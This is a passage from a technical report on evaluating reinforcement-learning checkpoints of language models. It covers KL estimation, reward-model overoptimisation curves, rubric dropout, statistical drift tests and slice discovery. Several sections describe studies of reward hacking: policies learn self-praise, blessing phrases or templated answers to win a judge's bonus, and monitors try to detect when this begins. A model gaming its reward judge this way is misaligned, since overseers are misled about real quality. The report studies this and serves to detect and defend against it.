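Testing the finished policy shows whether it beats the starting policy, but an earlier checkpoint may have been better than both. To find out, evaluators grade a series of checkpoints with the judges and prompts they chose before training.

### The procedure

Evaluators use the same prompts at every checkpoint, so that higher scores can't come from easier prompts. At step 0 and at regular intervals afterwards, the current policy generates new responses to every prompt, with the same sampling settings and length limit each time. The proxy (the reward model or training judge) and the reference judge then score the same responses. Evaluators also estimate the current policy's KL divergence from the starting policy and plot it, along with both scores, against the training step.

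If both scores rise, the policy is probably improving. If the proxy score rises while the reference score falls, the policy is probably overoptimised for the proxy. If KL keeps rising while both scores stay flat, the policy is changing in ways that affect neither score, and someone should read the responses.

### Estimating KL divergence from samples

The KL divergence of a checkpoint π from the starting policy is

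$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)\big]$$

There are too many possible responses to compute the KL divergence between a checkpoint and the starting policy exactly, but an evaluator can estimate it from a sample. For each response the checkpoint generates, the evaluator subtracts each token's log-probability under the starting policy from its log-probability under the checkpoint, then adds up the differences. The estimate is the average of these sums. Suppose a three-token response has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 under the checkpoint and 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6 under the starting policy. The differences are 0.69, 0 and 0.41, which add up to 1.10 nats.

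A single response can give a negative estimate, although the true divergence is never negative. In the earlier two-region example at τ = 0.5, each response in region B contributes 3.27 nats and every other response contributes −0.73. An average over 500 responses would be close to the true 1.38, with a standard error of 0.09. Both policies already compute a next-token distribution at each position, so evaluators can usually reduce this noise by calculating the full divergence between those distributions instead of using only the token the checkpoint sampled.

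The responses have to come from the checkpoint, because averaging over the starting policy's responses, with the sign reversed, estimates the divergence in the opposite direction, which is only 0.65 nats in the same example. It also matters whether a reported KL is per token or per response. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token is 1 nat for a 100-token answer and 5 nats for a 500-token one, so KL per response can rise just because the answers got longer.

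KL measures how far the policy has moved, but not which behaviours changed or whether they got worse. Suppose the starting policy opened 5% of its answers with "Certainly" and the trained policy opens all of them that way, but nothing else changed. The KL divergence is ln 20, or about 3 nats, yet the answers are about as good as before. In the two-region example, by contrast, the policy raised the share of a harmful region from 2% to 11% with a KL of only 0.1 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some changes increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially.

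They also found that KL grows roughly with the logarithm of *n* in best-of-*n* sampling, but grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-*n* both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. KL is therefore useful for comparing two runs of the same method, but a poor way to compare a PPO run with best-of-*n*.

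### The first overoptimisation curves

Measuring true quality at many points in many training runs would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They optimised policies against each proxy and recorded the gold score as optimisation proceeded. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

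With *d* standing for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two simple formulas fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The coefficient *a* sets how fast the score rises at first, and *b* sets how soon it turns down. The score peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-*n*, this means *a* − 2*bd* = 0, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), with a gain of *a*²/(4*b*). For reinforcement learning, it means *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b* = 0, so the peak is at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), with a gain of *b* exp(*a*/*b* − 1).

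With illustrative values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 148 responses. The gain at the peak is 1 standard deviation of the gold score, and it falls to zero at 16 nats. For reinforcement learning with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 standard deviations at 7.4 nats and falls to zero at about 55 nats.

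Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so stopping somewhat early loses little of the gain. If *x* is *d* divided by its value at the peak, the share of the peak gain is *x*(2 − *x*) for best-of-*n* and *x*(1 − ln *x*) for reinforcement learning, whatever the coefficients. Stopping at half the peak KL therefore keeps 91% of the gain for best-of-*n* and 95% for reinforcement learning. Going to twice the peak KL keeps 83% and 92%, respectively.

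The evidence for the best-of-*n* formula is unusually good because Gao and colleagues chose it using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it can't be right for very small amounts of training.

Larger proxies had smaller values of *b*, and policies could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of any size were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than expected, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping early. This result may depend on the training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues found a large benefit from a KL penalty, which could have the same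 explanation, because the penalty kept their policy from moving as far.

The design's main weakness is that it treats the gold model as correct by definition, like the gold-standard judge described earlier. The experiment therefore misses mistakes that the gold model shares with the proxies, and cases where labellers prefer worse answers. The curves are also averages over prompts, so they don't show on which prompts the policy got worse first.

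DPO and similar methods also overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL increased, and with weak penalties they often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the results don't specifically support the formula's logarithmic term.

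Developers using these methods can't rely on their training statistics for a warning. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among policies of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward was clearly related to the win rate. So developers have to generate responses at several points within the first pass through the training data and have a judge compare them.

### How far a given amount of data can take the policy

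Gao's group showed that more comparisons allow more optimisation but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget in nats, the gain in true reward can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In their model, every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of all responses are relevant to any given prompt. The best of *N* such responses is on average at most σ√(2 ln *N*) above the mean, and picking it takes about ln *N* nats. Together, these give the limit from *K*. The other limit arises because *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a prompt, so the data can't help a policy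 find the best of more than about 2*pM* responses.

A KL budget much above ln(*pM*) is therefore wasted, and one much below it leaves some of the data's value unused. With 100,000 comparisons and *p* = 1, the data limit is 12.2 nats and the gain is at most 4.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit to 14.5 nats but increase the maximum gain by only 9%. The formula is less useful for setting an actual budget, because nobody knows *p*. If *p* were one in a thousand, 100,000 comparisons would support only 5.3 nats. It is safer to use the formula for relative changes, since ten times as much data can justify about 2.3 more nats whatever *p* is.

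Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* could reach. With the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. But ln *M* explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(ln *M*) did. The results are strong evidence of sharply diminishing returns to data, but support for the square root comes mainly from the two larger proxies. In these experiments, the researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy rather than training one.

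The theory assumes that responses have unrelated rewards, so it leaves out regions of similar responses with similar errors, like those in this report's two-region example. It also assumes that the proxy gives each response its expected reward given the data, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score, never an inflated one. Under these assumptions a larger KL budget may not help, but it can't make the policy worse, so the theoretical curve levels off where Gao's curves fall. In the two-region example, B made up more than half of all responses at 1.4 nats. If the labellers' own preferences caused the error in B, no amount of data would make 1.4 nats safe, whatever the value of ln(*pM*).

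### Rubric rewards over 600 steps

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with about 30 rubric criteria each, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the current checkpoint answered the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the answers. The reference judge cost 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so using it for every training response would have been impractical.

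Both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. By step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240, although the training judge had scored those 360 steps as progress. In a parallel run on science questions, the reference score fell much further, dropping 21.5 points from its peak near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Meanwhile, the policies were earning 95–98% of the available reward on the training prompts.

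#### Whether the reference judge could be wrong

The reference judge is also a language model, and may be too strict or too lenient. Yang and colleagues argue that this can't explain the result, because a fixed bias would shift the judge's whole curve up or down and couldn't make it bend downwards while the other curve rises. They therefore rely on the divergence between the curves and draw no conclusion from the size of the gap.

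They admit one exception, a judge whose errors change as the policy changes. This exception also covers a judge whose standards never change, by the covariance formula for judges given earlier. Suppose a judge unfairly takes 10 points off any answer with headings, and training raises the share of such answers from 20% to 90%. The reference score drops by 7 points with no change in quality.

The exception could well apply here, because late in training the policy without dropout wrote largely in templates, with repeated headers and placeholder lists. On science questions, all of its late responses also reached the length limit. The judge may have marked answers down for their format or because they were cut off. Still, only a very large bias could explain a fall of 21.5 points, and answers made up of placeholder lists probably are worse. The medical decline of about 3 points is less certain,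 and a second reference judge from another company would be a sensible check on it.

#### The remedy and its effect by criterion type

The remedy is to drop a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. Suppose the policy learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary because this satisfies "well-organised". If half of the criteria are dropped, the summary earns no reward on about half of the steps. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. Testing always uses the full rubric.

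The table shows the percentage of criteria that the reference judge marked as met at step 600, for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

| Criterion type | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: clinical content | 50.2 | 53.6 | 54.1 |
| Medical: context-awareness (part of clinical) | 31.3 | 33.8 | 44.0 |
| Medical: communication | 35.4 | 37.6 | 35.9 |
| Science: comparison | 41.9 | 50.2 | 55.9 |
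| Science: limitation | 52.4 | 61.9 | 64.8 |
| Science: impact | 48.9 | 58.3 | 58.0 |
| Science: example | 59.5 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| Science: other | 50.9 | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Science: citation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The training judge marked nearly the same share of criteria as met in all three runs, between 87% and 90%, so its scores would not have revealed any of these differences. The largest gains were on criteria that require substance, such as comparing two methods or taking the patient's circumstances into account. Yang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation damages the demanding criteria first and that dropout protects them. The table is consistent with that, but it compares different runs at a single step. Showing which criteria deteriorated first would require the same breakdown for one run at steps 240 and 600.

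Dropping criteria mainly slowed the decline. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, the medical reference score was 28.2% with no criteria dropped, 29.2% with 30% dropped and 30.1% with 50% dropped. The science scores were 50.4%, 56.8% and 57.4%. The peaks were similar (31.2%, 30.9% and 31.5% in medicine), and even the better science run fell 16.4 points from its peak. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters.

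The medical improvement is hard to trust because nearly every setting had a single training run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter policy with 50% of medical criteria dropped, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. The two runs scored 26.2% and 23.1%, and the run without dropout scored 23.2%. Their main comparison uses the 26.2% run, which gives dropout a 3-point advantage, but the other run would have given it none. They also propose dropping similar criteria together in blocks, and they report that this adds another 2.8 points for the same policy, but that comparison uses the 23.1% run as the baseline. Averaging both runs of each kind reduces the advantage to under 1 point. The gains of 6 to 7 points in science are much larger than the difference between these two runs and are more likely to be real.

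Grading the medical run every 20 steps and keeping the checkpoint from step 240 would have worked about as well as using dropout. In science, the best checkpoint with dropout was 2.3 points better than the best one without it.

### Experiments where the onset is known

In an ordinary run, nobody knows for certain when the policy began to exploit the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which the flaw is known in advance. One judge scores the response by the rubric. A second judge looks for one chosen feature, and the response gets a bonus if it has it:

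$$\text{proxy reward} = \text{clean reward} + 0.5 \times [\text{feature present}]$$

The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a particular format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on instruction-following prompts (VerInstruct) and on HealthBench. They defined the start of exploitation as the first step at which the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature had both passed set thresholds. To make this choice less arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step.

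| Feature | Onset on VerInstruct | Onset on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | none | step 68 |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |
| Format | step 301 | none |

A bonus of the same size led to exploitation at step 68 in one run, at step 478 in another and not at all in two more, so a policy that shows no exploitation at step 400 may show it by step 500. Policies generally began exploiting features sooner if those features already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced them along with the answers. Once exploitation began, the feature's incidence rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run but one. Checkpoints 20 steps apart would record that rise in some detail, but checkpoints 200 steps apart could miss it.

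The onset dates mark when the feature became common, which may not be when the answers started getting worse. The bonus is the only difference between the two rewards, so the gap is always half the share of responses with the feature. The two conditions therefore measure much the same thing, and neither requires the clean reward to have fallen.

The VerInstruct policy that learned to praise itself ended up scoring 23.7% on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3% for a policy trained without the bonus. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a model judge, with 10.5 against 8.5. Outside tests are more likely to reveal this kind of damage if they cover the skill the training was meant to improve.

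Wang and colleagues also used the known dates to test whether a language-model agent could find the onset of exploitation from training logs. The agent had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy scores, but not to the clean reward or the feature. It compared early and late responses, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down the step at which it became common. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average over six runs. Simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed the exploitation in three of the six, probably because a self-praising answer can look fine until it is compared with earlier ones. All six runs contained exploitation, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

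### Whether a change exceeds the noise

A policy gives different answers each time it runs, and judges are inconsistent too, so two checkpoints will rarely get identical scores even if nothing has changed. Evaluators should compare them prompt by prompt. If the difference between two checkpoints on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.8 points. A drop of 3 points, like the medical one above, would then be hard to attribute to chance. With 100 prompts the standard error would be 2.5 points, and the same drop could easily be chance.

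An ordinary significance test will eventually give a false alarm if one keeps checking the results while collecting more responses. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2024) offers a test that allows repeated checking. The test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that two versions of a model behave differently. A small neural network, trained only on earlier results, learns which scores are typical of each version and places the bets.

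Suppose the bet gains 20% when the new version's answer is more toxic, loses 20% when the old version's is, and otherwise breaks even. If nothing has changed, wins and losses are equally likely and the gambler cannot make money on average. The chance of reaching $20 is then at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. If the new version is more toxic on 40% of prompts and less toxic on 20%, the money grows by about 2.8% per prompt and should reach $20 after about 106 prompts. Evaluators can stop as soon as the money reaches $20.

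Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models to remove their safety training, then compared 10 checkpoints of each with the original. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even at the checkpoints closest to the original, using at most 2,000 prompts. Larger changes took fewer prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5%. However, the 5% limit is guaranteed only for a single comparison. If a team tested 20 checkpoints separately and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm could be up to about 64%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the team would need to raise the test's threshold from $20 to $400.

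Training is supposed to change the policy, so a test for any change at all is useful only for behaviour that should stay the same, such as toxicity. For other behaviour, the test has a tolerance setting that reduces each payout so that betting on small changes doesn't win money. The test reports only that scores have changed, so evaluators still have to check whether they rose or fell.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, treats the whole evaluation as a measuring instrument that needs calibration. The first step is a *null test*, which compares two sets of responses from the same model. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much apparent drift is noise. The second step is to create drift of known strength and check that the instrument detects it. Kaplan does this by fine-tuning models on medical advice,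 a known share of which is subtly harmful. When the instrument detects no change, Kaplan also reports the largest change it could have missed. For example, a measured rise of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.8 does not rule out a fall of 1 point.

Kaplan asked 30 questions about whether a model would seek extra resources, each in six wordings. With 180 independent answers, a rate of 50% would have a standard error of 3.7 points. If the six wordings always got the same answer, there would be only 30 independent answers and the standard error would be 9.1 points. The instrument therefore treats each question, with all its wordings, as one statistical unit. It could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the judge, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

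An overall score can miss drift between checkpoints. In a preliminary run, two of seven kinds of behaviour shifted clearly, but the overall score did not move. Reasoning before answering can also mask nearly all of a model's drift. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even when up to three-quarters of its training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Evaluators should therefore test a reasoning policy with reasoning on and off if people may use it both ways. The experiments used two small models and deliberately harmful data, so it isn't clear how often ordinary reward training produces such hidden drift.

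Kaplan also points out that providers update models without changing their names. If the reference judge is such a model, its standards may change during a training run, and that change may look like drift in the policy. Saving every checkpoint's responses lets evaluators regrade them all with a single version of the judge.

### When to stop training

Evaluators should use the reference score to decide when to stop training, since the proxy score usually keeps rising past the best checkpoint. They can set a rule in advance, such as stopping once the reference score has been at least two standard errors below its best for three gradings in a row. A single low score is often noise. With gradings every 20 steps, waiting for three adds little training, and evaluators can still return to the best checkpoint. It is better to compare average scores across neighbouring checkpoints than single scores,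 and to confirm the final choice on the prompts kept unused for that purpose.

If several checkpoints are too close to tell apart, the earliest is usually the best choice. It has moved least from the starting policy, so it has had less opportunity to develop faults that the reference judge doesn't detect. Gao's curves suggest this choice lowers average quality only slightly.

A KL limit is a useful backup between gradings, but it has to come from experience with the same reward model and optimiser. In Gao's experiments, policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same KL, so a team could first train a small policy past its peak and use the KL at that peak as a provisional limit for a larger one. Response length, the share of responses that hit the length limit, and the self-internalization gap for rubric rewards are also easy to track. A sudden change in any of them is a good reason to grade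 the next checkpoint early, but is not enough by itself to justify stopping training.

A rule based on the average score can miss a failure in one region, as the two-region example showed. Each region with its own quota of prompts should therefore have its own limit. Training should pause if that region's reference score falls by more than the noise, even if the overall score is at its highest.

Instead of stopping, a team can collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance *d* into *k* such rounds would add *bd* ln *k* to the gain. For the reinforcement learning example above, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.36 to 3.24. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. If the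 error comes from the labellers' preferences, new comparisons won't correct it, and going back to an earlier checkpoint is safer than another round.

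## Finding the regions where the policy got worse

Suppose a trained policy beats its starting policy on 62% of the prompts that make up 95% of its traffic, but on only 30% of the other 5%. Its overall win rate is 60.4%. With 1,000 test prompts, that figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it would be hard to distinguish from the 62% the policy would have scored without the weak category. Evaluators have to test smaller groups to find the problem, but the more groups they test, the more likely it is that some will appear to have gotten worse by chance.

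### Categories known in advance

Evaluators should start with categories they can name before seeing any results, such as topics, languages or types of task. Of 1,000 random prompts, about 50 would fall in the weak category, and the policy would win on about 15 of them, or 30%. If training had made no difference there, it would win on about 50%, with a standard error of 7.1 points. The 20-point shortfall is 2.8 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in 200 tests.

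This passes a single test at the 5% level, which requires a *z* of 1.96. But an evaluator with 20 categories runs 20 such tests and should expect about one false alarm even if no category has changed. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Each category then has to pass at 0.25%, which requires a *z* of 3.02, and the weak category falls short of that. With 200 prompts from that category, the same 30% win rate gives a *z* of 5.7 and passes.

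For 20 categories, the number of prompts needed in each one for a 90% chance of detecting a true win rate of *p* is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{3.02 \times 0.5 + 1.28\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{0.5 - p}\right)^2$$

This comes to 110 prompts for a win rate of 30%, 460 for 40% and 1,840 for 45%. A quota of 200 per category is therefore enough to detect severe failures but much too small to detect mild ones.

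The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged categories that are false alarms. Each category has a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. Evaluators sort the p-values from smallest to largest. With *m* categories and a target rate *q*, they find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, then flag the first *k* categories. Suppose the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.0047 and 0.006, and the rest are above 0.1. At *q* = 5%, the limits for the first three are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so the procedure flags all three, while Bonferroni would flag only the first.

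All of these tests compare the win rate with 50%, because the aim is to find categories where the policy got worse. A category with a 52% win rate may deserve attention because it has gained less than the others, but it isn't a regional failure.

### Rare failures

Evaluators count failures directly when they are too rare to affect a win rate but serious enough to matter, such as a dangerous drug dose. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* responses with no failures, the rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (the *rule of three*). For example, if 300 medical answers contain no failures, the true rate could still be one in 100. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 answers with no failures.

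Showing that a rare failure has become more common is even harder. Suppose the starting policy fails once in 1,000 responses and the trained policy fails five times in 1,000. If the failure rate hadn't changed, six failures would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. When failures are this rare, prompts likely to cause the failure are more useful than a larger random sample.

### Groups that nobody has named

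Named categories cover only the groups somebody thought of. Researchers who work on image classifiers have developed *slice discovery* methods to find others. A slice is a set of examples that share some characteristic. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung are already being treated with a chest drain, and models can learn to look for the drain. They then make frequent errors on patients without one, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. Evaluators can't always measure accuracy on these patients separately, because the records may not show who had a drain.

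Domino, their method, has three steps, to which a careful user should add a fourth:

1. *Embed.* A pretrained model turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. Domino uses a model that also embeds text in the same space.
2. *Cluster by error.* A statistical model groups the images by their embeddings, their true labels and the classifier's predictions together. Images end up in the same group if they look alike and the classifier gets them wrong in the same way.
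3. *Describe.* The method finds the phrases whose text embeddings lie closest to each group.
4. *Validate.* The user collects new images that fit the description and checks whether the classifier really does worse on them.

To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems in which they knew the weak slice. Some slices were rare in the training data, some had unusually many wrong labels, and in others the classifier could rely on a misleading correlation, as with the drains. Domino found the right slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. This was good progress in 2022, but the best method available still missed most of the slices.

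#### Do the slices lead people to the right conclusion?

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could use these slices. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs on which an object detector had done badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from another method, PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the detector's errors. For each group, a student described the kind of photograph on which the detector seemed to fail. The researchers then found new photographs that fitted the description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

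They could check 136 of the 180 descriptions this way. People were right 73% of the time with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. All three people who saw a slice described it the same way for just 25% of the slices from the two methods.

Descriptions were no more likely to be right when the slice looked convincing. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted a description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two methods. This is because the methods look for errors, so they may select the failures from a group on which the model usually succeeds. Suppose a detector misses the stop sign in 40 of 400 snowy photographs, no more often than in other weather. A method that gathers 20 of those failures produces a slice with only snowy photographs and an accuracy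 of zero. Anyone who looked at it would conclude that the detector fails in snow. Checking for counterexamples, here snowy photographs where the detector succeeded, would correct this mistake.

#### More recent methods

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, separated the search from the measurement. They fitted a version of Domino on one set of medical images and measured accuracy on another. Their version doesn't need the true labels to form groups. For an image with embedding *z* and predicted label $\hat{y}$, the weight of group *j* is proportional to

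$$P(S_j)\; P(z \mid S_j)\; P(\hat{y} \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The setting γ controls how much the classifier's predictions affect the grouping. If γ is low, each group contains similar images, but the groups may not differ much in accuracy. If γ is very high, the groups differ in accuracy, but the images within each group may have little else in common.

On chest X-rays, the method repeatedly found groups with an accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. Dividing the patients by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other conditions, produced no group with accuracy that low. This is good evidence that recorded attributes can miss large differences in accuracy. But the method's groups matched those attributes poorly, so someone would still have to work out what the patients in each group had in common.

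A more dramatic result, a group of 738 skin lesions that the classifier labeled with 5% accuracy, is harder to interpret. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so the classifier must have wrongly called nearly all of the others malignant. Because the method groups images partly by prediction, the group may consist largely of the classifier's false positives.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object to having an outside model write the descriptions, because it can describe what the failures look like without identifying why the classifier got them wrong. Their method works on classifiers that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then predict the diagnosis from those concepts. It clusters the errors by the concepts that most affect the diagnosis, so each description refers to something the classifier used. Language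 models don't normally have such a layer of named concepts, so the method doesn't apply to them directly, but with them too, a phrase that fits a set of bad responses may not explain them.

### From labelled images to open-ended responses

Clustering by error works for an image classifier because each of its predictions is right or wrong. A response to a prompt like "How should I tell my sister I'm moving abroad?" has no correct label, so *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares two language models instead of looking for one model's errors. This suits policy testing well, since the starting policy is an obvious model to compare against.

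Slice discovery also works on prompts if the trained policy's win rate on each prompt replaces the classifier's error. To measure the win rate, both policies answer each prompt several times and a reference judge compares the answers. Each policy must answer more than once because otherwise a single unlucky answer would count as a failure on that prompt. Evaluators then embed the prompts, cluster them by content and win rate, and test each cluster on new prompts.

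Clustering prompts won't find failures that are spread across every topic. Evaluators need to compare the text of the responses to find these, and language models can now do much of this reading.

### Having a model describe the difference

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) presents a method for comparing a model before and after any change, including training. The method embeds a large set of prompts and clusters them by meaning. Both versions of the model then answer every prompt with the same sampling settings. Comparing answers within a cluster makes it less likely that a difference in topic will be mistaken for a difference between the models.

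Each cluster's prompts are divided into two sets, one for proposing a difference between the two versions and one for testing it. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first set and describes how the versions differ. Another model, the discriminator, receives this description and one answer from the second set, with no label showing which version wrote the answer. The discriminator scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one version rather than the other.

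If the description is useful, the two versions' answers should get different scores. Pope and colleagues measure this with the *AUC*, the probability that a random answer from one version scores higher than a random answer from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. They use a Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the two sets of scores, to check whether the difference could be due to chance, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to keep the false discovery rate at 5%. A language model then summarises the descriptions that passed. Writing and testing each description cost about nine cents.

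#### Recovering planted personas

To check the method against known differences, Pope and colleagues compared a Gemini model with the same model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas, with four runs for each persona. In every run, the method looked for differences in 35 sets of prompts about other traits. On average, 34.6 of the 35 descriptions passed the test, with an average AUC of 0.94.

A separate model judged whether each description matched the planted persona. Its judgments agreed with people's about as often as people agreed with each other. Every run had at least one match, but one match among 35 is a weak test. The average is more informative, with 65% of the sets producing a match. The remaining descriptions, about a third, reliably separated the two versions without identifying what had changed. Most of these described related but vaguer traits.

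This was also a fairly easy test, because Pope and colleagues chose personas that show up clearly in open-ended text, and an explicit instruction probably changes behaviour more than a side effect of training does.

#### Side effects of real changes

They then examined three real changes to Llama models. The first was *distillation*, in which Llama 3.1 8B was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The second was a direct edit of ten facts in a model's weights, and the third was an attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from Persona (personality statements), BOLD (prompts about people and social groups) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

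| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Distillation was meant to teach reasoning, and the distilled model did reason step by step and stay on topic more than the original. It also more often described itself as an AI without personal goals, supported human oversight and rejected harmful requests, while the original sometimes took on characters who wanted power or secrecy. Pope and colleagues suggest that the distilled model picked up values DeepSeek-R1 had learned from human feedback. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and training on any consistent set of assistant-like answers might have had a similar effect.

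The edited model is the best argument for reading full responses. A standard personality test, which measures only whether a model is more likely to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No", showed almost no change. But in longer answers, the model kept changing the subject to the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and it described entertainers as political figures. One of the edited facts was about Tirana, Albania's capital.

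The Harry Potter results depended heavily on the prompts. The method found nothing on the Persona prompts, which are personality statements, but on BOLD it found that the model gave vaguer and less accurate descriptions of people. The difference was small, with an average AUC of 0.59.

#### What a passing description means

A description can pass even if part of it is false, because it only has to help the discriminator tell the two versions apart. For example, "more cautious and less accurate" might pass only because the trained policy is more cautious. Pope and colleagues note that many descriptions combine several differences and shouldn't be read as accurate in every clause. Evaluators should split such a description into separate claims and test each one.

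A difference can also be an improvement, as most of the changes from distillation appear to be. To find out whether the policy got worse, the evaluator has to give new answers that fit the description to a reference judge, chosen as described earlier.

### Regions made up of responses

Training doesn't change the size of a region of prompts. If 5% of users ask about medicine, 5% still will after the policy changes, so the win rate on medical prompts is a complete measure of how the policy did there. But a region of responses can grow or shrink as the policy changes, which makes it easy to measure incorrectly.

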